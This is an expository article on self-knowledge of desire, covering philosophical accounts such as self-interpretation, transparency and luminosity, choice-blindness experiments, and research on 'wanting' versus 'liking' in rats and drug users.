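# Whether an agent can know all of its own desires: people, formal models and artificial agents

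## What it would mean to know all of one's own desires

In philosophy, self-knowledge is knowledge of one's own mental states, such as feelings, thoughts, beliefs and desires. Most philosophers since Descartes have held that a person knows her own mental states more securely than she knows the outside world, or at least in a way that nobody else can. A much stronger idea is that this knowledge is complete. An agent is self-omniscient about its desires if, whenever it has a desire, it knows that it does. This definition applies to anything that can want and know things, which may be a person, an idealised decision-maker in a formal model or a computer program.

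A desire here is a state that disposes an agent to bring something about. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, Nora wants tea, so she will typically make herself a cup, or feel the urge to if she doesn't get one soon. Everyday speech also uses "want" more narrowly, for an attraction to something one expects to enjoy. Marcus distinguishes the two senses in *Knowing what you Want*. A man can board a bus because he wants to get to Atlanta, yet expect no pleasure from the ride or the arrival. He has a desire in the first sense, which is the sense relevant to self-omniscience.

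### Missing a desire and misreading one

Few philosophers, if any, now think that people know everything in their own minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) gives the example of Kate, who trusts her therapist's insight into her. He tells her that she distrusts her mother, and she believes him, but she in fact trusts her mother. Kate therefore has a false belief about her own attitude and does not know the attitude she really has. Trust is not a desire, but Kate could make the same mistake about a desire if her therapist persuaded her that she wants to move far away from her mother when she in fact wants to stay close.

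Kate lacks both self-omniscience and infallibility, which makes the two easy to confuse. An infallible agent is never wrong when it believes that it has a certain desire. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* points out that an agent could have either property without the other. For example, an agent might have exactly two desires, for tea and for sleep. If its only belief about its desires is that it wants tea, it is infallible but has missed the desire for sleep. If it knows about both desires and also believes that it wants fame, it is self-omniscient but wrong about fame.

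Let D be the set of desires an agent has, B the set it believes it has, and K the set it knows it has. Knowledge requires true belief, so K is a subset of both D and B. Self-omniscience is the claim that D ⊆ K, and infallibility is the claim that B ⊆ D. Neither claim implies the other, and if both hold for an agent, then D = K = B.

An agent that never forms any belief about its desires has an empty B, so it is infallible by default. Self-omniscience can't be achieved so easily. An agent could believe that it wants everything there is to want, which would include all its real desires, but its beliefs about those desires would be true only by luck and so would not be knowledge.

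Self-opacity is any failure of self-omniscience or infallibility. An agent can be ignorant of a desire, or it can be in error about what it wants. The Internet Encyclopedia's example is a jealous lover, who may never notice her jealousy or may firmly believe that she is not jealous. For desires, the practical difference is large. An unnoticed desire still influences behaviour, but the agent's plans take no account of it. If the agent misidentifies a desire, it plans around the mistake and may work for years towards something it does not want.

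Kate went wrong by taking somebody else's word, and defenders of infallibility usually set such cases aside. They claim only that people cannot err by introspection, the way of learning about one's own mental states that nobody else can use. Philosophers and psychologists now reject even this version almost uniformly, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Self-omniscience has no such restriction, because its definition doesn't specify where the knowledge comes from. An agent could therefore be self-omniscient and still be alienated from its desires, if it knew them only because someone else had told it. Marcus illustrates this with a desire of the pleasure kind. Issa is hungry and cannot tell what for. Her roommate Rudy tells her that she wants ice cream, since she is always happy when she chooses it and always regrets choosing anything else. She believes him and goes to the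 freezer. Marcus argues that even if Rudy is right and Issa now knows what she wants, she is acting on his advice about what will please her, not on the desire itself.

### Why a desire is harder to know than a pain

Many philosophers hold that a sensation is just the way it seems. If it seems to Kate that her knee hurts, then it hurts, and she can't be mistaken. The philosopher Paul Churchland questioned this by imagining a captured spy whose torturers press a hot iron to his back nineteen times and then, without his seeing, an ice cube. The spy will at first think he is in pain because he expects to be. But the mistake lasts only a moment and takes an elaborate set-up to produce.

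People can be mistaken about their desires even in ordinary circumstances. A standing desire, one that persists while its owner is thinking about something else, consists at least partly in dispositions to act, reason and feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of wanting lemonade, which is partly a matter of being disposed to go to the refrigerator if one believes there is lemonade in it, and to feel happy at the prospect of drinking some. A disposition is a fact about what would happen in various circumstances, most of which are absent at any given moment. Someone who looks inward therefore finds at best a present thought or pang, and not the rest of the pattern.

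Some desires are much easier to know than others. Lawlor (2009), in *Knowing What One Wants*, grants that a thirsty person may well know without any effort that they want a cool drink. She doubts that the same holds for a desire to have one's mother-in-law move in, or even to buy a particular pair of shoes. Byrne, in *Knowing What I Want*, draws a similar distinction using the example of Jim, an office worker. When Jim says he wants tea, people take his word for it, and he earns this authority by drinking the tea and being visibly satisfied. If he says he wants to run the company, nobody would find it strange to ask whether he really does. Unlike his desire for tea, which is tested within minutes, this ambition may go untested for twenty years.

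Desires also depend on one another. An agent wants some things, its final goals, for their own sake and others only as means. Byrne describes a man who goes to a dinner he expects to hate because his companion would otherwise take offence and refuse to publish his poetry. Byrne would say that the man doesn't want to go. If a desire is whatever disposes an agent to act, he does want to go, but only as a means to getting his poems published. He might know every step of this plan and still be wrong about whether he wants to be published for the sake of readers, money or his father's approval. This differs from a mistake about the world, such as that of a passenger who boards the bus to Albuquerque believing it goes to Atlanta. The passenger knows where he wants to go but is wrong about where the bus is going.

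A preference is a desire for one option over another. An agent's stated preference is what it says it prefers, and its revealed preference is what its choices show. Choices can mislead as well as words, so when the two conflict, the stated preference isn't always the mistaken one. The passenger's choice of bus, for example, looks like a preference for Albuquerque. Choices also don't show desires for the options an agent rejects. Another of Byrne's diners picks an Indian restaurant across the street over a sushi bar across town, but he wants the sushi too.

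Some economists are behaviourists, who hold that talk of preferences only re-describes what people do, as Dietrich and List (2012) explain in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*. On this view, an agent that misstates its preferences has only predicted its own choices badly. Dietrich and List defend the opposite view, mentalism, which holds that preferences are real but unobservable, like electrons. Self-opacity in the full sense requires something like mentalism, because there must be a state that the agent doesn't know it has.

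### How anyone knows a desire

The oldest explanation is that the mind contains an inner monitor. John Locke compared it to a sense, and the twentieth-century philosopher David Armstrong called it a self-scanning process. It takes in mental states and produces beliefs about them, so a desire for tea produces the belief that one wants tea. This is an ordinary causal link, and it can fail. The monitor might have no access to some desires and might represent others incorrectly. Self-omniscience would require a monitor that had access to every desire and represented each one correctly.

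Lawlor thinks it clear that people do not find their desires by scanning their consciousness. Byrne argues against at least a partial monitor, a mechanism that detects sensations while some other method handles beliefs. If people had such a mechanism, it should sometimes fail while the other method still worked. A person with this fault would know her beliefs as well as anyone, but would have to infer that her shin itched from noticing that she was scratching it. Nobody seems ever to have met such a person. The argument is weaker against a monitor that detects every kind of mental state, since a single mechanism could fail for all of them together.

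Lawlor's own account is a form of self-interpretation: working out one's states by inference from evidence such as one's behaviour, feelings and inner speech. Her central case is Katherine, who is watching her young son sleep when the words "have another" run through her head. They startle her. They might express a desire for a second child, or a question, or a passing thought, and hearing them does not settle which. So she begins to notice things. She lingers over the memory of a newborn's weight while putting away clothes her son has outgrown. She feels something like envy when an acquaintance announces a pregnancy. She tries out the sentence "I think I want another" to see whether it sticks, and it may not. She can also rehearse the future on purpose, by imagining a baby in her arms and noticing whether the picture makes her happy. What she is looking for, on Lawlor's account, is the likeliest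 cause of all these promptings. If the likeliest cause is a desire for a child, she may conclude that she has one. (Peter Carruthers holds a related theory, on which people read their own attitudes with the same faculty they use on others.)

Lawlor insists that Katherine's question differs from the question of what she ought to want. Some philosophers, including Richard Moran, hold that a rational person normally learns what she wants by making up her mind about what is worth wanting. Katherine, however, feels that she is looking for an existing fact about whether she wants a child, not making up her mind, and that finding it matters a good deal.

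If Lawlor is right, self-opacity should be common, because inferences about causes often go wrong. Envy of a pregnant acquaintance could come from a desire for a child or from loneliness. Lawlor also mentions that not knowing is uncomfortable. If Katherine never reaches an answer, she will come under pressure to adopt one that fits her inaction, such as "I wanted it, but not enough". An answer adopted for that reason could easily be false.

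Byrne explains self-knowledge of desire by having people look outward. He starts from a remark of Gareth Evans's about belief: someone asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war considers the state of the world, and not the state of her mind. This works out as a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p. Anyone who applies the rule already believes p, so the belief she ends up with is bound to be true. For desires Byrne first tries the rule that if an option is the best, you should believe that you want it. It fails in both directions. The man who would also enjoy sushi knows that he wants it although it isn't the best option, and the man facing the tedious dinner takes the best option available without thinking that he wants to. Byrne therefore settles on a weaker rule:

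> If doing something is a desirable option, believe that you want to do it.

"Desirable" here means having the qualities that make people want things, such as being pleasant or delicious. It does not mean "desired", which would make the rule circular.

Unlike the rule for belief, this one doesn't guarantee true beliefs. Byrne gives the counterexample of a man lying miserably on a sofa who knows that a bicycle ride in the sunshine would be delightful but doesn't want to go. Byrne replies that people mostly want what they find desirable, so the rule usually yields true beliefs. He adds an exception to explain why the man doesn't wrongly conclude that he wants to cycle. The man knows that he intends to stay put but sees nothing desirable or better about doing so, and if he wanted to cycle, he would be on his bicycle.

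Ashwell (2012) shows in *Deep, dark…or transparent?* that the exception does not go far enough. She judges that having children in a loving home would be valuable, but she finds in herself no desire for any. She also thinks the childless life she intends to lead has a lot going for it. Byrne's exception applies only when the intended option has nothing in its favour, so by his rule she should conclude that she wants children, which she knows is false. Ashwell adds that the exception fails even in the sofa case. A man who sees no point in staying on the sofa, but stays, can only be relying on the fact that he doesn't feel like going out. He must know what he wants before he knows what he intends, so he can't work out his desires from his intentions.

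This seems right, and it seriously undermines the idea that people find out that they want an option by judging it desirable. Ashwell suggests that people instead go by how things look to them. Someone can believe her dentist that flossing is worthwhile even though it doesn't look at all attractive to her, and another glass of wine can look attractive to someone who is sure that it would be a mistake. But this account requires a capacity for things to look valuable, and probably a causal link from desires to those looks. That link can break, so the account has the same weakness as the inner monitor.

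On all three accounts, an agent can have a desire without believing that it does. Some philosophers deny this, including Sydney Shoemaker, who argued that a rational agent with the concept of desire must be aware of what it wants.

### A desire that fades by noon

A defender of self-omniscience might make the weaker claim that people overlook desires only through inattention, and can discover any desire they have if they look hard enough. Philosophers call a state luminous if whoever is in it is always in a position to know that they are. Timothy Williamson, quoted in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs* (De Rizzo 2025), takes "in a position to know" to mean that no obstacle prevents the person from knowing, so if she does what she can to settle the question, she knows. Anyone who knows a thing is in a position to know it, so self-omniscient agents would have luminous desires.

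Williamson argued in 2000 that almost no state is luminous. His example was feeling cold, but Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, lists having a desire among the states his argument covers. For a desire it runs like this. A smoker wakes at dawn craving a cigarette. The craving drains away so slowly that he cannot tell one millisecond from the next, and by noon it has gone. All morning he concentrates on whether he wants a cigarette, so that whenever he is in a position to know that he does, he knows it. Number the milliseconds from 0 to n, where six hours make n about 21.6 million. Now consider four claims:

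1. At moment 0 he wants a cigarette.
2. At moment n he does not.
3. If he wants one at moment i, he knows at moment i that he wants one.
4. If he knows at moment i that he wants one, he still wants one at moment i + 1.

He wants a cigarette at moment 0 (claim 1), so he knows that he wants one (claim 3), so he still wants one at moment 1 (claim 4). Repeating the last two steps shows that he wants one at moment 2, at moment 3, and eventually at moment n, which contradicts claim 2. At least one of the claims is therefore false. The first two describe the morning and the third is luminosity, so the argument refutes luminosity only if the fourth is true.

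The argument for claim 4 assumes that a belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. Suppose moment i is the last at which the smoker wants a cigarette, and he believes then that he wants one. He cannot detect so small a change in his desire, so he could easily have still believed this a moment later, when it was false. By this standard, his belief at moment i is true but is not knowledge.

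Berker replies in *Luminosity Regained* (2008) that the argument assumes what it needs to prove. It works only if a person's beliefs about a state can fail to match that state even under ideal reflection, and no defender of luminosity would grant that. Perhaps the smoker's belief stops at the same instant as the craving. Srinivasan answers that even then, the smoker's last true belief was unsafe if there is a very similar possible morning in which the belief outlasts the craving. She thinks creatures like us are disposed to have beliefs that linger in this way, and she presents this as an empirical claim.

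Srinivasan seems to have the stronger argument about desires. Berker's reply requires a close connection between wanting something and believing, on reflection, that one wants it, but Katherine can reflect for months without arriving at a settled belief. Still, Srinivasan's argument shows only that the smoker lacks knowledge of his desire around the point where the craving ends, since at dawn he knows very well that he wants a cigarette. The argument also doesn't obviously apply to an agent whose desires switch on and off in discrete steps and whose beliefs about them switch at the same moments in every similar case.

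The failures that matter in practice are much bigger than the smoker's last millisecond. They raise the questions of why agents misunderstand what they want, whether an agent's designer can remove the misunderstanding, and whether every complex mind made of separate parts must have it.

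## People who defend choices they did not make

If people infer their desires, as Lawlor thinks Katherine does, they should sometimes get them wrong without noticing. Psychologists have been looking for such mistakes for about fifty years.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked passing shoppers which pair was the best quality (*Telling More Than We Can Know*, 1977). The pairs were identical, but 40% of the 52 shoppers chose the rightmost pair and 12% chose the leftmost. When asked why, shoppers mentioned qualities such as the knit or the workmanship. Nobody mentioned position, and when the experimenters suggested it, almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

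Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no access to the causes of their own choices. On their view, a shopper explains her choice the way a stranger would, by looking for a plausible cause. A fine knit is a more plausible reason for liking stockings than their place on the table.

This is a claim about why people prefer things. A shopper could be right that she prefers the fourth pair and wrong only about the reason. Nisbett and Wilson granted in 1977 that people know their own evaluations and plans better than an observer does. In *Strangers to Ourselves* (2002), Wilson also conceded that when conscious thought produces a response, the person does have privileged access to its cause, and that he and Nisbett had been wrong about such cases.

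The stocking experiment also can't show that any particular shopper was mistaken. The bias towards the right appears only in the totals, and someone who chose the fourth pair may really have liked the feel of it. Johansson, Hall and colleagues note in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that Nisbett and Wilson's article is perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, yet nobody had built a research programme on it. They offer their own method, choice blindness, to fill this gap. The experimenter hands someone the option she turned down, as if she had picked it, and asks why she chose it.

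### The swapped photographs

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes the first published experiment of this kind, which used a card trick and had 120 participants. In each trial, the experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces, and the participant pointed at the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. On some trials, the participant then picked it up and explained the choice.

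Each participant saw 15 pairs. On the seventh, tenth and fourteenth, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the opposite face behind each photograph. After laying the cards down, the experimenter slid the copy behind the chosen photograph to the participant and covered the original with a sleeve. The participant was then holding the face rejected about two seconds earlier.

The researchers excluded two participants who saw how the trick worked because the experimenter fumbled it. The other 118 went through 354 swaps and noticed 46 of them, or 13%, at the time. When the researchers also counted everyone who later claimed to have noticed, the total was no more than 26%. Participants had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to choose. Those with unlimited time did slightly better, but still noticed no more than 27% of swaps at the time. Participants did no better when the two faces looked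 very different.

Some of the participants' explanations fitted only the face they had been tricked into holding. For example, someone who had picked a blonde might say they liked the woman's dark hair, which can't have been the reason for the original choice. Other explanations fitted only the face the participant had really picked, such as a remark about a smile, made while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Most were too general to assign to either face. Independent raters compared the explanations with the reasons people gave for choices that nobody had tampered with, and found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence.

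Psychologists call an invented explanation that the person giving it believes a confabulation. Some patients whose brain hemispheres were surgically disconnected also confabulate. Even if invented reasons look just like ordinary ones, it doesn't follow that ordinary ones are mostly invented, a radical possibility that Johansson and colleagues mention. False alibis can sound exactly like true ones, for example, without most alibis being false.

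Participants also overestimated their ability to notice the swaps. The researchers described the experiment as hypothetical to people who had missed every swap, and 84% said they would notice one.

Strictly, these findings concern felt attraction, since participants could not keep the photographs or meet the people in them. A preference for a jam is closer to a desire in the full sense. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) set up a tasting stall in a supermarket in Lund, Sweden, posing as consultants checking the quality of the shop's jam and tea. Each of 180 shoppers tasted two jams and smelled two teas, rated each sample out of ten and said which of each pair was better. They were then asked to try the preferred sample again and explain the choice. The jars had a lid at both ends and a divider in the middle. For one of the two products, the experimenter secretly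 turned the jars over before the second try, so the shopper sampled the jam or tea they had just rejected.

Shoppers objected immediately to about 14% of the swaps. The researchers also counted a swap as detected if the shopper claimed afterwards to have noticed it, or said that the sample seemed stronger or sweeter the second time. By this count, shoppers detected 33.3% of the jam swaps and 32.2% of the tea swaps. Even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, they missed at least half.

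Half of the shoppers knew they would take home whichever product they chose. Hall and colleagues expected this to make them more careful. For jam it made no difference, and for tea the shoppers who expected a gift noticed fewer swaps (19.6%, compared with 46.3% for those who expected nothing). The tea result is weak evidence on its own, but neither result supports the idea that people would notice the swaps if they had something to gain.

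### A mistake that comes true

Someone who defends a jam she did not choose has made a false statement about what she prefers. If that were all, she would go back to her real preference the next time she chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* by having people choose a second time.

They ran the card trick on 40 participants, again with 15 pairs of faces and three swaps per participant. After explaining a choice, participants rated both faces in the pair out of ten. Then they went through all 15 pairs again without swaps, and finally rated every face on its own, in random order.

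When there had been no swap, participants picked the same face again 93.3% of the time. After a swap, this fell to 56.6%. Among participants who hadn't noticed the swap, it fell to 43.8%, so they chose the face they had originally rejected more often than not. In the final round, participants rated their original pick 1.2 points above its rival if there had been no swap, but only 0.2 points above it if there had. Most of this difference came from participants liking the rejected face more, while their liking for the original pick changed little.

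The economist Keith Chen and the psychologist Jane Risen pointed out a flaw in earlier experiments on whether choosing a thing makes people like it more. Somebody who picks one painting over another probably already liked it slightly better, so later ratings will tend to favour it even if choosing had no effect. The card trick avoids this problem because the experimenter decides which face the participant appears to have chosen. The experimenters also assigned swaps at random, and the comparison between 93.3% and 56.6% includes the swaps that participants noticed, so the drop can't come from selecting the people with the weakest preferences.

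Participants may have come to like a face more because they had looked at it for longer. To test this, the researchers showed 20 further participants the rejected face for ten seconds, without pretending that they had chosen it. These participants kept their original choice 78.3% of the time, against about 62% for another 20 who went through the swap. The difference is only just statistically significant, so looking may account for some of the effect, but probably not all of it.

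Johansson and colleagues favour an explanation based on self-perception theory, the view that people learn what they like partly by observing what they choose. A participant who seems to have chosen a face infers from this false evidence that she likes it, and then comes to like it. She is wrong when she first says that she prefers the face, but by the second round she may well be right, because the mistake has changed her preference.

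This makes such mistakes hard to detect from outside. An observer would naturally check a stated preference against later choices, and here the two often agree, even though the statement was false when the participant made it. Johansson and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen without a conjuror. A person who prefers one option but picks the other in a random lapse might then come to prefer the option they picked, by the same inference.

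### Politeness, forgetting and indifference

Sceptics suspect that participants notice the swap and are too polite to mention it. If so, participants know what they prefer, and the experiments show only that people will lie to a researcher. Johansson and colleagues replied in 2013 that people explain swapped choices just as confidently as real ones, and that those who admitted noticing changed their preferences much less than the others. The second point is weaker than it looks, because those who spoke up may have had the firmest preferences.

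Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested the suspicion in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. They showed 41 people pairs of colour photographs on a computer and asked them to choose one from each pair. On eight of the 30 trials, the screen then showed the photograph they had not chosen for five seconds before they explained their choice. An eye-tracker measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps. Afterwards the researchers told them that some photographs had been swapped and asked them to pick out the affected pairs from a sheet showing all 30. Participants identified 83% of the swaps they had not objected to. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they didn't mention.

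Ten of the 41 participants never objected during the task. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. One participant responded to the first two swaps by saying things like "Huh? I did not choose that" and then explained the choice anyway. Others kept quiet for a while because they thought they had pressed the wrong key.

This is serious evidence against the original detection rates. Johansson and colleagues let participants sort through the pictures afterwards only if they said they had noticed something, so anyone who noticed a swap but politely denied it was never tested. They also cited unpublished measurements in which pupils did not widen when participants failed to mention a swap. Grassi and colleagues point out that a later paper by Pärnamets, Johansson and others (2023) found that pupils did widen in such cases.

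The figure of 83% doesn't apply to preferences, however, because participants in that experiment were guessing which photograph had scored higher in a photography contest, not saying which one they liked. Grassi and colleagues also ran a version in which 23 people chose the more attractive of two black-and-white faces, as in 2005. These participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. Some of those identifications may have been reconstructions, too, since someone who sees both faces again and remembers talking about the one she likes less can work out that they were swapped. In all, participants neither mentioned nor later identified about a quarter of the swapped faces, although their pupils widened even at these.

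The changed ratings in the 2013 study are also hard to explain as politeness. To fake them, a participant would have had to remember which of 30 faces, shown one at a time, the experimenter had handed over. Grassi and colleagues found that people remember such faces poorly.

Forgetting does not seem to explain why people miss changes to their own ratings. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) had 88 people rate how sympathetic they found 20 faces. They then asked participants to explain some of the ratings, after secretly moving three of these by three points on a ten-point scale. Participants missed nearly 41% of the changes. But when the researchers revealed the changes and asked for the original ratings, participants gave the altered one in only 3% of trials, so they evidently still remembered most of the information.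 The evidence is more mixed for choices, since Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom found that people often remembered the swapped picture as the one they had picked.

Even if forgetting explained everything, the participants would still be wrong about their own preferences. A preference between two faces normally lasts, as the 93.3% shows. Someone who prefers one face, forgets having picked it and declares that she prefers the other has a false belief about a preference she still has. A second look at both faces did not reliably correct such mistakes in the 2013 experiment, where participants returned to their original choice less than half the time after an unnoticed swap.

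The remaining possibility is that participants had no real preference to be wrong about. Some said as much, including one of Grassi and colleagues' participants, who called a choice "a 50:50 decision". People who felt surer of their choices also objected to more swaps. In the supermarket, shoppers who missed a jam swap had rated the two jams closer together than those who caught it. Grassi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which children choosing between familiar chocolate brands noticed about 85% of swaps.

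Total indifference doesn't fit the results, though, because indifferent people would not pick the same face again 93.3% of the time. Johansson and colleagues add that a choice blindness survey on prominent moral issues had a detection rate of only 50%, and ask whether anyone wants to conclude that half the Swedish population has no view on them. Weak preferences are much more plausible. Even a participant who really was indifferent would be mistaken about her desires. She says that she prefers this face and gives her reasons, so she believes that she has a desire which doesn't exist, and she isn't infallible. Her indifference would change the description of the second round, because the swap would then have created a preference where there had been none.

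The experiments overstate how often people fail to notice the switch, and nobody knows by how much in the ones that use card tricks. It still seems likely that some people sincerely misreport a mild preference within seconds of acting on it, and that the misreport can then shape what they prefer. None of this shows that people are equally confused about what they care about most.

### People who know what matters to them

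Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people are good at saying how much each feature of an option matters to them. We would expect them to be poor at this if they generally explained their choices as a stranger would.

They recruited 300 Americans for each of three studies. In two of these, participants chose 100 times between two imaginary homes to rent. Each home had nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the third study, the options were real films, with attributes such as plot and dialogue, and participants had to watch the trailer for one of the films they chose. At the end, everyone said how much weight they thought they had given each attribute.

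The researchers then worked out the weights from the choices. In the standard model, the value of a home is

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where each x is the home's score on one attribute and each w is the weight that the participant gives to that attribute. The participant takes the home with the higher V. Given 100 choices, a computer can search for the weights that fit them best. Only 40% of participants chose in this way. The others took short cuts, such as looking at a single attribute and ignoring the rest, and the researchers fitted models for those as well. (Earlier studies had assumed that everyone used the full formula, which probably made people look more ignorant of themselves than they were.)

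Each participant now had nine stated weights and nine fitted ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets rose and fell exactly together, and 0 that they were unrelated. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in the other and 0.57 for films. About half of the participants in the home studies had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the result. Their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher. Researchers have since compared stated and fitted weights in language models in the same way.

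Morris and colleagues tested whether participants were merely inferring their weights from their own choices. They showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that person to guess the weights. The observers' average correlation was 0.17 lower than the participants' for homes and 0.25 lower for films. Participants therefore knew something about their own preferences that their choices did not reveal. This counts against Nisbett and Wilson's view that people explain themselves as a stranger would. It doesn't count against Lawlor's view, because Katherine draws on feelings and inner speech, which no observer could have seen.

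Differences between the tasks help reconcile these results with choice blindness. Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing and listed every attribute in words, whereas someone picking the more attractive of two faces has no such list. Participants probably did much of their weighing of kitchens against traffic consciously, and Wilson had already conceded that people can know the causes of what they do consciously.

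They were also far from self-omniscient. Only 35% to 47% correctly reported which short cuts they had and hadn't used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Some people's reports were almost perfect and others' were worse than chance, and people's opinions of their own insight did not predict their accuracy. The questions also covered only the attributes on the list, so they would not have detected a tendency to favour whichever home came first on the screen, like the shoppers' tendency to favour the stockings on the right.

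## Wanting something without liking it

Pursuing something and enjoying it depend on different systems in the brain, and one can change without the other. The experiments with jam and photographs treat both as parts of a single preference. Researchers expect a shopper who likes one jam better to choose it, say that she prefers it and enjoy eating it more. Because pursuit and enjoyment can differ, it is not obvious which state is the desire when a person's words and actions disagree, or what she is wrong about.

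The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge have argued since the late 1980s that wanting is separate from liking. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), they call the process that drives pursuit "wanting" and the process that produces pleasure "liking". They keep the quotation marks around "wanting" because, in their sense, it can occur without any conscious desire.

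### Rats that starve beside food they enjoy

A rat can't say how much it wants or likes its food, so researchers measure "wanting" by what the rat does to get food, such as how fast it runs or how hard it works. To measure "liking", they put a solution straight into the rat's mouth, so that it doesn't have to seek anything, and watch its face. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Apes, monkeys and human infants make similar faces.

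In the 1980s, most researchers thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. Robinson and Berridge agreed, so they expected rats to lick their lips less at sweet tastes after a drug had blocked their dopamine receptors, but the drug made no difference. They then used a neurotoxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine connections to two brain regions involved in reward. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine there never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they licked their lips as much as normal rats when the researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths.

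The rats' facial reactions still followed the value of the food, which suggests that the licking was not just a reflex that had survived the damage. When the researchers taught the rats to associate the sweet taste with something unpleasant, the rats began to gape at it. A drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine also made them lick their lips more at another sweet taste. Nobody can tell from a face exactly what a rat feels, however.

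Rats with so little dopamine might also want food but be unable to go and get it. The opposite experiment helps address this possibility. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued and ate more food but showed no more "liking" for it. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of research on the loss of pleasure, describes the same pattern across several studies. Raising dopamine made rats run more eagerly towards sweet food and work harder for it, and blocking dopamine had the reverse effect, but neither reliably changed "liking".

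Pleasure seems to depend instead on a few small areas, which *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* calls "hedonic hotspots". The circuit they form is more easily disrupted than the large dopamine system, which may be why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

Evidence from people is consistent with the experiments on rats. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want rewards, but not how much they say they like them. Patients with Parkinson's disease, whose brains have lost much of their dopamine, give normal ratings to the taste of a milkshake even if they are too apathetic to seek one out. The drug results also show that people have some access to their own "wanting", because their reports of it fall when dopamine does.

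Robinson and Berridge use the separation between "wanting" and "liking" to explain addiction. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and to anything associated with it, and the change can last for years. Since dopamine drives "wanting" and not "liking", these people feel more and more drawn to the drug without enjoying it more. The older explanation, that addicts take drugs to escape the misery of withdrawal, doesn't account for relapses months after withdrawal has ended, though withdrawal certainly matters to many addicts.

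An addict of this kind may know both that he wants the drug and that he won't enjoy it much. So the separation of wanting from liking doesn't by itself show that anyone wants something without realising it.

### Three thousand presses for an injection

Lamb, Preston and colleagues (1991), in *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts*, tested whether people with a history of heroin use would work for very small doses of morphine. Each weekday, their five volunteers could earn one injection by pressing a lever 3,000 times. The injection stayed the same for a week at a time and contained either a placebo or 3.75, 7.5, 15 or 30 milligrams of morphine. The volunteers also reported how much they liked the drug, whether they could detect it and what they thought it was.

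The volunteers did not keep pressing for the placebo. All five worked for the three larger doses, and four worked for 3.75 milligrams, although their reports on this dose did not differ from those on the placebo. The middle doses had inconsistent effects on the ratings. The volunteers reported liking the drug and identified it as "dope" only at 30 milligrams, eight times the smallest dose.

The placebo weeks are the most informative part of the design. If the volunteers had been pressing out of boredom or to please the researchers, they should have pressed for the placebo as well. They did not, so the smallest dose must have had some effect on them that the placebo lacked, though they did not report it. But with only five people, a small difference in the ratings would be easy to miss. Volunteers might also have felt slightly more comfortable later in the day without connecting this to the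 injection.

A bigger problem with treating this as a case of unnoticed desire is that the measures Lamb and colleagues list cover the drug's effects, not whether the volunteer wants the next injection. Someone who has just pressed a lever 3,000 times could very well say that he wants another injection, even if he can't feel what the drug does. The study is good evidence that people will work for a drug without reporting that they like it, but much weaker evidence that they don't know they want it.

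A study of cocaine users, which Robinson and Berridge also discuss, comes closer. Participants could press either of two buttons to receive infusions. On one day, one button delivered salt water and the other delivered too little cocaine to have a detectable effect on the heart or circulation. The participants said both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more. The researcher, Fischman, said they often insisted they had been trying both buttons equally. If so, they were wrong about what they had been doing as well as why. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the participants "wanted" the cocaine without consciously desiring it or taking conscious pleasure in it. This reading seems reasonable, although Fischman's summary of what participants told her is weaker evidence than their answers to a fixed set of questions would be.

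How hard people work for something depends partly on what else they could have, so three thousand presses do not necessarily show a powerful desire. In *Reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in human opioid abusers* (Heishman, Schuh and Schuster, 2000), five male opioid users divided their work between morphine and money. The larger the dose, the more they worked for morphine and the less for money. When the researchers doubled the pay from one dollar to two for each completed stretch of work, the men worked less for the smallest dose that had previously attracted them, but no less for the largest. A desire for a barely noticeable dose, if it exists, is therefore probably weak, like the preferences between faces that people failed to defend in the card trick.

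People's ratings of a drug often don't match how much of it they take, but hidden "wanting" isn't always the reason. *Translational medications development for methamphetamine use disorder*, a review of possible treatments, notes that other medicines change people's ratings of a drug more readily than they change how much people will work for it. In those cases, people's reports change but their behaviour doesn't, which is roughly the reverse of what happened with the low doses of morphine.

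Reports of craving are also useful. Robinson and Berridge cite an analysis of many studies in which a one-unit rise in measures of craving and exposure to drug cues went with more than double the odds of later drug use or relapse. Most people strongly drawn to a drug probably know it, though Robinson and Berridge suspect that unnoticed "wanting" deserves more attention than it gets.

### Expecting to enjoy it

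The addict who expects little pleasure from his next dose, and gets little, has predicted his feelings correctly. In a more ordinary case of wanting without liking, someone pursues a thing because she expects to enjoy it, then finds that she doesn't.

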